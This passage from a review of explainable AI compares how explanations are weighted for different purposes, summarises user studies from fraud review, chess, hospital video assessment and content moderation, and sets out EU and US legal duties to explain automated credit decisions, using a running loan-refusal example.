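As intended, the weights change how the first two explanations rank for each purpose. The formula scores higher than the counterfactual for auditing and lower for decision support. But the chatbot scores higher than both for both purposes, because its other strengths make up for being wrong. Pinto and Paquette's approach avoids this problem. They argue that an explanation must reach a minimum level of both faithfulness and intelligibility to be useful, so more of one can't make up for too little of the other. An evaluator could first reject explanations that fall below either minimum,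 then use weights to choose among the rest.

*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) uses weights in a similar way. It rates five families of methods on seven properties and combines the ratings into three scores, roughly for auditors, users and developers. Before any adjustment for context, extracted rules get 5.0 out of 5 for auditors but 2.6 for users. Counterfactuals get 5.0 for users and 2.4 for auditors, and SHAP does best for developers, with 4.9. These results fit the loan example well. However, fidelity counts only towards the developers' score, so a false counterfactual would still get 5.0 for users. The ratings also come largely from the literature, so they reflect a method's reputation more than its performance in a particular system.

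### Measures for developers and measures for auditors

The participants in the Dagstuhl seminar thought that Liao and colleagues' list was too technical. They wanted to add effects on people, including trust, reliance, mental effort and how well a person and an AI system perform together. They then chose measures for two of the purposes:

| | Improving a model | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Main measures | Performance; the explanation's stability, faithfulness and actionability; people's understanding of it and of its limits | The auditor's actual understanding; fidelity and stability; coverage of as many cases as possible; the auditor's stated trust |
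| Secondary measures | Change in trust | – |
| Less relevant or not relevant | End-user satisfaction | Team performance, reliance |

When an explanation is meant to help people improve a model, the final test is whether the model gets better. Stumpf and colleagues warn that comparing the model's accuracy before and after a correction isn't enough, because an expert might have found the fault without an explanation. The experiment also needs a second group who try to improve the model without explanations.

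One of the seminar's groups sketched such an experiment for a system that sorts images of tumours into five types. Medical experts would review 20 images, about three of them misclassified, and correct the system's mistakes. Some would see explanations and others would not. The researchers would then retrain the model on the corrections and test it on new images. The experts need some mistakes to correct, but too many might reduce their trust in the system and distort the other measurements.

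Reliance means acting on a system's output, and it is appropriate when people follow correct outputs and reject wrong ones. It matters for a loan officer, as does team performance, which the bank can measure by counting the sound decisions the officer and the system reach together. An auditor checks whether the system meets set criteria, such as not using a protected characteristic. The auditor makes no decisions based on the system's advice, so neither reliance nor team performance can be measured. An explanation that helps officers approve the right applicants could still be useless for detecting that the model penalizes women.

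The auditor's stated trust is an odd measure of an explanation's quality. An auditor who discovers discrimination ought to trust the system less, so a good explanation will sometimes lower the trust score. The score is informative here only if the evaluator already knows whether the system deserves trust.

The seminar and the surveyed experts agreed that auditors need faithful explanations that cover a great deal, but they disagreed about stability. The seminar counted it among the most important measures for auditing, while the experts gave it 3.83, its joint lowest rating for any purpose. *Position* is closer to the seminar, recommending robustness for regulatory audits and fast computation for interactive debugging. How much stability matters may depend on the audit. An auditor who generalises from a sample of explained refusals needs explanations that hold for similar cases, but one who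 investigates a single complaint may not.

An auditor can't learn everything they want to know from explanations of the model. Stumpf and colleagues point out that a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the data can't fully show which refusals were mistakes. The auditor also has to examine the lender, not just its model, to judge whether it told applicants enough and whether its procedure was fair.

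### The job an explanation has to do

Gilpin and colleagues, in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, use the term "functional role" for what someone will do with an explanation. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. To improve the car, the developer wants to know how it interpreted its sensor data. The passenger wants to know that it hit the wall to save a life. A court wants to know which rules led to the decision, so it can determine who is responsible for the damage. Gilpin and colleagues argue that an explanation that serves one of these roles is useless for the others.

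The role determines what information the explanation needs, the audience's knowledge determines its detail and vocabulary, and the system's access to its own reasoning limits what it can truthfully convey. Gilpin and colleagues suggest a "nutrition label" that would state an explanation's intended purpose and rate its interpretability, accuracy, elaborateness (depth of detail) and faithfulness separately. A bank could then label a counterfactual explanation as suitable for an applicant who wants to reapply but not for an audit.

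They also propose how faithful an explanation should be for each role: high for debugging and establishing responsibility, medium for everyday use, and low for the people affected by a decision, whose explanations are supposed to build confidence. The low standard is hard to defend, because the same paper warns against systems that people trust although they don't deserve it, and an unfaithful explanation that builds confidence can easily lead to such trust. It also conflicts with the crowd workers' ratings, which put faithfulness first.

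"Confidence" is what a company wants from the people it affects. An applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs an explanation faithful enough to show which recorded payments counted and by how much. An evaluator who judges an explanation by the giver's purpose instead of the seeker's could approve one that works against the person reading it.

### Time, stakes and rules

Even for the same purpose, an explanation that suits one setting may fail in another. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, group the circumstances that matter into four factors:

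- **Audience:** who receives the explanation, how expert they are and how much time they have.
- **Impact:** what harm the system could do, and how an explanation might help.
- **Regulation:** which rules apply and which fundamental rights are at stake.
- **Operation:** whether the system needs explanations to work well, for example to obtain a safety certificate or the trust of its users.

Their general rule is that greater potential harm justifies more explanation. A serious accident calls for a detailed account because it may establish who was responsible and prevent another. A viewer who wonders why Netflix recommended a series would gain little from such an account, and its costs would far outweigh the benefit. Beaudouin and colleagues count seven kinds of cost, including design work, lost accuracy, the storage of records and the exposure of trade secrets.

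A matrix can show which explanations a system needs before anyone decides on their detail. In CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas cross five purposes, which they derived from European and French law, with four audiences. (CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a research body whose members include regulators, companies and universities.) This is their matrix for a police system that detects terrorism risks, where "both" means global and local explanations:

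| Audience | Control the system's performance | Evaluate one result | Empower people and correct imbalances of information | Contest a decision | Make public administration transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data science team | Both | – | – | – | – |
| Human operator | Both | Local | – | – | – |
| Affected person | – | – | Global | Both | Both |
| Regulator, judge or auditor | Both | Local | – | Both | Both |

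Maxwell and Dumas also filled in the matrix for a social media site that detects terrorist content. The result is the same except that the last column is empty, because the site isn't a public authority. Yet a wrongly deleted post is usually much less serious than a wrongful police intervention. The matrix shows who needs an explanation and for what, but not how detailed or quick it should be. CERRE therefore adds the operational context, meaning whether someone receives the explanation while designing the system, while supervising it as it runs, before acting on one output, or when investigating afterwards.

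In an example from Beaudouin and colleagues, a partly automated car fails to recognise a cyclist. The driver needs to know only that the car hasn't seen the cyclist, while someone investigating a crash needs a full record of how the car reached its decisions. The table compares these two people with two from the loan example and lists the qualities each seems to need most.

| Person | Purpose | Time available | What is at stake | Useful explanation | Qualities that come first |
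|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Supervise the car | Seconds | A life | A warning that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist | Compactness, comprehensibility, actionability |
| Crash investigator | Find the cause | Weeks or months | Liability, and future accidents | A log of inputs, decisions and outputs | Faithfulness, completeness |
| Loan officer | Evaluate one result | Minutes | A bad loan or a wrong refusal | The main reasons, and how confident the model is | Comprehensibility, uncertainty communication, interactivity |
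| Applicant | Contest the refusal | An evening or more | Access to credit | The recorded inputs and their effect on the score | Faithfulness, actionability |

The driver faces the highest stakes but needs the shortest explanation. Greater harm still justifies more explanation, but someone with little time should not receive it all at once. The car therefore has to give the driver a brief warning and also record enough for an investigator to reconstruct the crash.

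How difficult an explanation can be also depends on how much time people have. One expert in Liao and colleagues' study thought an explanation for adjusting a system's settings could be harder to understand, because the user can stop and think. Liao and colleagues also cite research in which people who had to decide quickly were less interested in global explanations and preferred fewer distractions. A loan officer with a queue of customers might therefore do better with two reasons than with the whole formula, although the officer could use the formula in a training course.

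Keeping the fuller record takes storage space and can conflict with privacy law. Beaudouin and colleagues mention a proposed recorder for self-driving cars that could store only the last three hours of driving, and note that privacy law generally requires companies to delete personal data as soon as possible. For a bank, the inputs, score and model version behind each refusal take up little space, but they are sensitive. Deleting them after a month protects refused applicants' privacy, but an applicant who complains after six months can no longer find out which two payments counted.

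## Do explanations fitted to their audience work better?

Much of the case for fitting explanations to their audience rests on argument or on surveys, such as one in which Liao and colleagues asked people to rate qualities of explanations for imagined tasks. Experiments support parts of the case, but some of the most careful ones found no benefit from explanations at all.

### Two backgrounds, three robots

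*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) proposed a simple first test, which is to give the same explanation to two related groups, such as engineers and passengers of self-driving cars, and see whether they perceive it differently. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *The Who in XAI* with 96 undergraduates and 83 online workers. The undergraduates were taking an AI course at a large US university and had already taken exams on the type of learning algorithm used in the experiment. The online workers were of similar age and education but knew nothing about AI or programming.

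Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. The first gave reasons in ordinary language. The second announced each move ("I will move right"). The third displayed unlabelled numbers, the algorithm's estimates of the future reward from each possible move. The robot always chose the move with the highest number, but the numbers did not show why one was higher than another. Participants then ranked the robots on five scales, including understandability, intelligence and their confidence in each robot.

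Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall, and their rankings of it did not differ significantly. The AI students had about twice the odds of giving the robot with numbers a higher ranking (1 ÷ 0.465 = 2.15), while the online workers had about twice the odds of giving the robot that announced its moves a higher ranking.

The students found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers but considered the robot with numbers more intelligent. Many assumed they could use the numbers to repair the robot if it failed, although few had worked out what the numbers meant. Some online workers also thought the numbers showed intelligence, including one who gave not understanding them as the reason. Both groups were mistaken, since all three robots ran the same algorithm and none was more intelligent than the others. Something similar might happen at a bank if data scientists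 trusted a table of Shapley values because they thought they could work with it, while loan officers trusted it because it seemed too sophisticated for them to question.

These results give only limited support for giving each audience a separate explanation. Both groups ranked the same explanation first, though background changed the order of second and third. Ehsan and colleagues measured perceptions, so we don't know whether the students could have used the numbers to repair a robot, or whether the reasons would have helped anyone predict its next move.

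### Age, gender and personality

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, looked at finer differences between people. They asked 149 online participants to play moderators at a social media company, where an AI system had labelled comments as toxic or non-toxic. The explanations came from LIME, a widely used feature attribution method that fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around one case. For each comment, LIME highlighted the ten words that had counted most towards the label. Participants had 20 minutes to check up to 100 comments, and then took a 15-point test of how well they understood the system.

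Nimmo and colleagues recorded eight characteristics of the participants, and only age and openness, a personality trait, were related to the test score. Scores were about 0.6 points lower for each additional ten years of age, and about half a point lower for each additional point of openness on a seven-point scale. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The researchers were wary of the openness result because their short personality questionnaire measures that trait poorly. Gender and previous experience with AI had no detectable relation to understanding, trust or engagement.

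They therefore doubt that personalising explanations to such traits is worthwhile. A system would first have to question its users, and designers don't yet know what kind of explanation would help older users in particular.

The two studies are compatible because they compared different people. Ehsan and colleagues chose groups whose knowledge of AI differed as much as possible. Nimmo and colleagues had almost no experts, and 95% of their participants scored between 1 and 4 on a 0-to-10 scale of AI experience, so their study could hardly have detected an effect of expertise. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a person's background may affect which explanation they prefer without affecting how much they understand. Everyone in Nimmo and colleagues' study saw the same kind of explanation, so it could not show whether a personalised one would have helped. Nimmo and colleagues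 recommend looking for differences between larger groups, such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators. Their results are a reason not to write one refusal letter for open-minded applicants and another for the rest, but they are not evidence about whether applicants and developers need different explanations.

A bank that grouped its readers by "experience with AI" would have to decide which kind of experience it meant, because different kinds can have different effects. In surveys for *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), people with several years of data science experience were more confident that they could interpret explanations, while less experienced people doubted that LIME or SHAP would help them find faults in a system they were building. When Truss and colleagues added model-written explanations to XAI charts, people who used AI often gained more trust than those who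 rarely did, but previous exposure to XAI tools had the opposite effect.

### Fraud analysts at their own work

A method's success may depend more on the task than on the reader's background. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran an application-grounded evaluation with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed payments to an online retailer that were hard for the retailer's model to classify. The analysts first saw only the transaction details, then the details with the model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a feature attribution method for models made of decision trees, and each listed the six inputs that contributed most to the score.

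Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Half of the transactions in the first study were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the second, which matched the retailer's real review queue. The analysts could now also pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they normally would. The researchers added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing random inputs and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a timestamp.

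| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
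| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Details, score and random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Details, score and irrelevant inputs | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In 2021, the score reduced the analysts' accuracy to about chance level, and the explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. That improvement was not statistically significant, though, and the analysts were most accurate with the transaction details alone. In 2022, the score made them faster and more accurate. None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy or lost revenue compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down. Random inputs did about as well as real explanations.

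Lost revenue measures what the retailer cares about better than accuracy does. After consulting the analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that a legitimate order brings in four times its value, counting the customer's future orders. Blocking it by mistake costs 0.8 times its value on average, because the customer may pay another way or come back later. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value. This gives:

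Share of revenue lost = (0.8 × legitimate orders blocked + 3 × fraudulent orders approved) ÷ (4 × all legitimate orders)

All three quantities are measured in money. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders of equal value, 15 of them fraudulent, and approves them all. The analyst's accuracy is 85%, higher than any in the table, but the retailer loses (3 × 15) ÷ (4 × 85) = 13.2% of its possible revenue, a worse loss than any in the table. An explanation that encouraged analysts to approve every order would therefore score very well on accuracy.

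This measure reflects only the retailer's interests. When the analyst blocks an honest customer's payment, it includes the 0.8 that the shop expects to lose, but not the customer's embarrassment or a missed birthday present. A bank that judged its loan explanations by profit alone would likewise leave out the interests of refused applicants.

The second study had only three analysts, so it is far from conclusive. The analysts saw the explanations in a fixed order, with SHAP first and the shams last, so they may have become better at ignoring explanations. They also got no feedback that might have taught them to use the explanations well.

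Nobody had designed these explanations specifically for fraud analysts. In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for other information, such as whether the highlighted inputs matched their team's past decisions and how accurate the explanations had been on earlier transactions. They also wanted a layout that put everything important on one screen. Amarasinghe and colleagues concluded that researchers should develop methods for specific use cases instead of general-purpose methods.

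### Predicting the AI is a different task from using it

Researchers often replace the real task with a simplified one, such as predicting the AI's answer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether both tasks give the same results. They showed people 24 photographs of meals, along with a simulated AI's judgement of whether each meal's fat content was above a given percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar meals that the AI had used for comparison, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

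In one online experiment, 183 people predicted an AI's answers about the fat content of meals. In another, participants judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's advice. The AI's explanations either showed similar meals or listed ingredients. The people who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the similar meals, while those who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. Yet the decision-makers noticed the AI's errors better when they saw similar meals. For example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error a person could spot by comparing the photographs.

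A designer who asked the decision-makers which explanation they liked would therefore have chosen the less useful one. Asking the people in the simplified task would have led to the better choice, but only by luck, because they had done a different task.

Buçinca and colleagues argue that predicting the AI's answers forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making a decision can ignore them. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in that the people predicting the AI's answers saw the true fat content, which the decision-makers had to estimate.

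Amarasinghe and colleagues go further and say that people rarely have to predict a model's output in real life. That is true of fraud analysts and loan officers, but not of people who have been refused a loan. An applicant deciding whether to reapply needs to predict what the bank's model will do, so a prediction test is very close to the applicant's task, though it is a poor substitute for the loan officer's.

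### Clinicians who asked to see the video

Developers can fit an explanation to its users by watching them work. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed a Norwegian development team for 18 months as it tried to make an AI system useful to three hospital clinicians. The system estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Clinicians usually can't diagnose the disorder confidently until a child is one or two years old, and they rely heavily on experience they find hard to put into words.

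The team first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians couldn't say, even when they saw mock-ups. The developers then decided to show them predictions without any explanation and wait for questions. The hospital allowed the clinicians to see each infant's prediction only after they had decided on that infant's further care.

For the first infant, the system gave a risk of 1%, and the clinicians agreed and asked no questions. For the second, it again gave 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video, rather than how it worked, so that she could tell whether its reasoning matched hers.

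The developers then spent three days observing the clinic. When the clinicians disagreed about an infant, the clinician who had noticed signs of cerebral palsy replayed a ten-second passage of video until her colleagues saw them too. The developers copied this practice by making a graph of the estimated risk for each five-second stretch of the video, so that the clinicians could go straight to a suspicious passage and judge it for themselves.

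The third infant's overall risk was 8%, but the graph rose near the end of the video. The clinicians watched that part again and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing by itself. In the hardest case, the eighth infant, the system estimated a risk of 76%, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician wondered what she had missed, watched the video again and carried out a further assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs, but decided to watch the child more closely.

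The developers had expected to need methods such as SHAP and LIME. They felt responsible for whether the model's predictions were right, so they wanted to know which patterns it had found. They had assumed the clinicians wanted the same. But the clinicians were responsible for the infant, so they wanted to compare the prediction with their own judgment. The two groups therefore needed different explanations of the same model.

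The graph shows when the estimated risk rose but not what raised it, a weakness that the clinicians' approval could hide. The clinicians saw a clenched fist and compared it with what the model had supposedly detected, but the model might have reacted to something else in the same five seconds. People who supply the reason themselves are likely to find it convincing. The graph would be of little help to a developer who suspects that the model has learned something irrelevant, such as the way parents hold their phones.

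Sporsem and colleagues describe how three clinicians reacted to predictions for nine infants. The study had no comparison group. It is good evidence that observation can uncover needs that interviews miss, but it can't establish whether the graph improved diagnoses, or whether the extra attention to the eighth infant was beneficial or needlessly worried the parents.

### Satisfaction with an empty explanation

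The Norwegian team judged its graph largely by whether the clinicians trusted and used it. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested how reliable such reactions are by including placebic explanations, which sound like explanations but tell people nothing new. Online participants practised on up to ten chess puzzles while a computer recommended moves, then solved up to five without help. One group got no explanations, another got placebic ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the third got useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning that the pawn attacks both pieces at once.

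The researchers scored each puzzle as 1 ÷ √(moves × seconds), so that mistakes and delays both lowered the score. A two-move solution in 50 seconds would score 1 ÷ √100 = 0.1.

| Group | Average score in practice | Average score in the test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.119 | 0.110 | −7% |
| Empty explanations | 0.130 | 0.102 | −21% |
| Useful explanations | 0.126 | 0.129 | +2% |

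A score of 0.129 corresponds to a two-move solution in 30 seconds, and 0.102 to one in 48 seconds. The difference between the groups with these two scores was statistically significant, but the difference between useful explanations and none was not. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the groups, and people did not rate the useful explanations as more informative than the empty ones. Asking people only for their opinions would therefore have missed the one benefit the experiment found.

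Shymanski and colleagues expected empty explanations to please people more than no explanations, but the empty ones did not. One possible reason is that people were annoyed when each message briefly blurred the rest of the screen. The test scores also need to be interpreted cautiously, because only 70 people remained in that part of the analysis. The researchers had excluded 163 of the 371 attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. If the explanations affected who gave up, these exclusions could have distorted the comparison.

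Other experiments also found a gap between people's opinions and their performance. Among Nimmo and colleagues' participants, how well people thought they understood the system had almost no correlation with how well they did (0.014). The fraud analysts were sure of their decisions in 24% of cases with the score alone and in 36% with LIME, but their decisions were no better with LIME. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when they were given misleading explanations as when they were given truthful ones that revealed the bias.

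Experts' ratings may still help weed out bad explanations, although a high rating doesn't show that an explanation works. The fraud analysts rated the random and irrelevant explanations much lower than the real ones. But the chess players, most of whom called themselves beginners or intermediate players, apparently could not tell an empty explanation from a useful one. This is worrying for refused applicants, who usually know less about credit scoring than fraud analysts know about fraud.

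### Is the method at fault, or the fit?

Some critics think that fitting explanations to their audience won't fix the usual methods. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that post-hoc explanation is paradoxical. It explains a black box through a second, simpler model or through estimates of how much each input matters. If the second model matched the first exactly, the first would not be a black box and would need no explanation. The second model must therefore differ from the first, so it is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to check predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, in place of explanations meant to win users' trust.

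The argument is strong against a simplified model that stands in for the whole system, but weaker against more limited explanations, which can be incomplete without being false. A counterfactual, for example, can be exactly true because it comes from running the model itself. The graph of cerebral palsy risk also came from the model's own predictions, so it didn't rely on a second model that could differ from the original.

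Afroogh and colleagues limit their criticism to post-hoc explanations meant to build users' trust, and accept that the same tools can help with debugging. One of their four proposals, "User-Sensible AI", would fit systems to particular communities of users. They cite Hoffman, who analysed 34 XAI systems and found that people made most sense of a system when they could interact with it and adapt it, although few systems allowed this.

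The fraud experiments are consistent with both views. Afroogh and colleagues could say that the attributions failed because post-hoc methods are flawed, while Amarasinghe and colleagues could say that they failed because nobody had designed them for the job. The Norwegian study doesn't show which view is right, because the developers changed both the method and the fit when they gave up on XAI techniques and built the graph.

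The evidence supports fitting an explanation to a task and then testing it on that task, using a measure of success that matters to the person doing it. It gives little reason to adjust explanations to personality or gender. None of these experiments compared a fitted explanation with a good general one for the same users, so it is harder to say whether the fitted one works better. A direct test in the Norwegian hospital would give the clinicians and the developers both the risk graph and a display of the patterns the model had learned. If fit matters, the clinicians should make better diagnoses using the graph, and the developers should find more faults using the display of patterns.

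## What do the law and regulators count as an adequate explanation?

Researchers who test explanations choose their participants and define success. A legal duty to explain settles much of this in advance, because it determines who must explain, who may ask and what the explanation should make possible. Europe's leading case on this duty began with a phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month.

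### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused to give a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such ratings, made the assessment. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Dun & Bradstreet argued in court that trade secrets excused it from telling her more, and lost in October 2019.

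The company had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". That score suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had explained enough, even though the company had added nothing since the ruling. CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert wanted it to reveal CK's data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted it to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

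The Viennese court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU began with the word "meaningful". Some language versions of the GDPR stress that the information should be useful or relevant, others that it should be important, and the English and German wording can also mean that it should be easy to understand. The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the right, which in automated decisions is mainly to let people give their point of view and contest the outcome, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons.

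The judges derived from this a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also be able to understand how the company used them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't use the excuse that its system is too complicated to explain.

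The judges also suggested that, in a case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the judges left the decision to the Viennese court and did not require counterfactuals.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet described to CK, the company has to explain how it arrived at the real one. But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, so CK has no automatic right to the other scores that would have let her check the explanation herself.

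A company can no longer decide alone to withhold an explanation on trade secret grounds. If it believes that an explanation would reveal secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An applicant who distrusts the company can therefore rely on the authority or court to examine the evidence. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The process is slow, though. CK won her case in October 2019, and more than five years later the judges in Luxembourg were still deciding what that entitled her to.

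### The three loan explanations under the Court's test

If the bank's software refused the loan without any human involvement, the GDPR right clearly applies, but none of the three explanations is sure to satisfy it by itself.

| Explanation | Does it identify the data used? | Does it convey how the bank used them? | Main weakness under the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula | Yes, all three inputs | Yes, to a reader who can do the arithmetic | May not be intelligible |
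| The feature attribution | Yes, all three inputs | Only in comparison with a reference applicant | The bank chose the reference |
| The debt-ratio counterfactual | Only the debt ratio | In part | Leaves out income and missed payments |

The judges ruled that providing only a complex formula is not enough. The bank's formula has three inputs and fits on one line, so a court might accept it with a short worked example. A court would certainly reject a neural network's weights. The counterfactual resembles what the judges suggested, but on its own it doesn't show that the bank also used income and missed payments.

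A better letter would combine them. It could list the recorded inputs (28,000 euros, 45%, two missed payments), give the score of 22 and the required 40, and state that each missed payment lowered the score by 10 points. It could add that the bank would have approved the loan with a debt ratio of 22.5%, or with no missed payments on record. An applicant who disputes both payments would then know that the dispute is worth pursuing.

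The duty to identify the data used also rules out some misleading explanations. In the example from Martens and colleagues, the lender that didn't mention using gender would have to disclose it. The duty is less effective when a model never receives a person's gender but infers something like it from their shopping.

A judge applies the test by reading the explanation and deciding whether the person could follow it, without measuring whether they did. But in the chess experiment, people could not reliably tell an empty explanation from a useful one by their own impressions. A bank could get better evidence by giving its letter to a sample of applicants and asking them what would have changed the decision. Even then, a counterfactual may reveal little about any case except the one it describes, as the results on informativeness showed.

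### Who owes what to whom in the EU

CK got her refusal from the phone operator but was entitled to an explanation from the credit-assessment company. This follows from a December 2023 CJEU ruling about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, which held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it. *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recounts the judges' worry that otherwise nobody could explain the decision, since the bureau would have no duty to do so and the lender would probably lack the information. The ruling makes it more likely that the organisation with the duty to explain also has the information it needs. The article also notes that it is unclear what happens when a score is only one factor among several. If the bureau sells the bank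 a figure of −20, which the bank adds to its figures for income and debts, it isn't obvious that the bureau has made a decision.

The GDPR right is also limited to decisions made solely by automated means. It doesn't apply when a loan officer reads the file and makes up their own mind. An officer who merely approves whatever the software recommends doesn't remove the right, because European courts and data protection authorities have refused to count such approval as human involvement. Two newer laws cover decisions that people and software make together.

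| Provision | Explanation giver | Explanation seeker | What the giver owes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation in control of the data processing | A person subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | To give their view and contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive (2023), Article 18(8) | The lender | A consumer whose credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | To give their view and ask for a review |
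| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | A person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output | The role of the AI system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision | To exercise other rights, such as contesting the decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | Instructions covering the system's purpose, abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output | To use and oversee the system properly |

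Of these, the Consumer Credit Directive gives the refused applicant the most. It covers a refusal where the loan officer made the final decision, and it provides for human intervention and a right to have the bank review the case, as well as an explanation. Member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026.

Article 86 also covers what people did with the system's output, so a bank would have to explain whether the officer treated the 22 as final or as one consideration. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right, so for consumer loans it may mostly cover what those other laws leave out.

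Article 13 requires the company that built the model to give instructions to the deployer, here the bank. The bank needs to know, for example, if the model performs badly for freelancers. The applicant has no right to those instructions, although the quality of the explanation they receive may depend on them. A bank that builds its own model is both provider and deployer, and has to write the instructions for its own staff.

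Annex III of the AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but the duties that come with this status have been delayed. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amending regulation took effect. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. This delay covers Article 13. It is less clear whether it also covers Article 86, which depends on the same definition of a high-risk system but is in the section on remedies in Chapter IX, not the chapter with the postponed duties. An applicant refused a loan in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR and the directive.

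### Principal reasons in the United States

For decades, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them how to request these. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. This duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it would still apply if an agency withdrew its guidance on how to apply it to AI.

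The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also allows the lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The bank could therefore write only "missed payments, income, debt ratio". The applicant would learn which data mattered most, but not that they were 18 points short or what would have made up the difference. Under the CJEU's standard, such a letter covers which data the bank used but leaves out most of how it used them.

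The commentary addresses the problem of the reference applicant by giving two acceptable methods for a scoring system. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of people who scored at or slightly above the minimum or of all applicants. Suppose people who only just passed have an average income of 33,000 euros, a debt ratio of 40% and one missed payment, for a score of 41, while all applicants have an average income of 45,000 euros, a debt ratio of 35% and 0.5 missed payments, for a score of 62.

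| Comparison | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | First reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | −5 | −4 | −10 | Missed payments |
| All applicants | −17 | −8 | −15 | Income |

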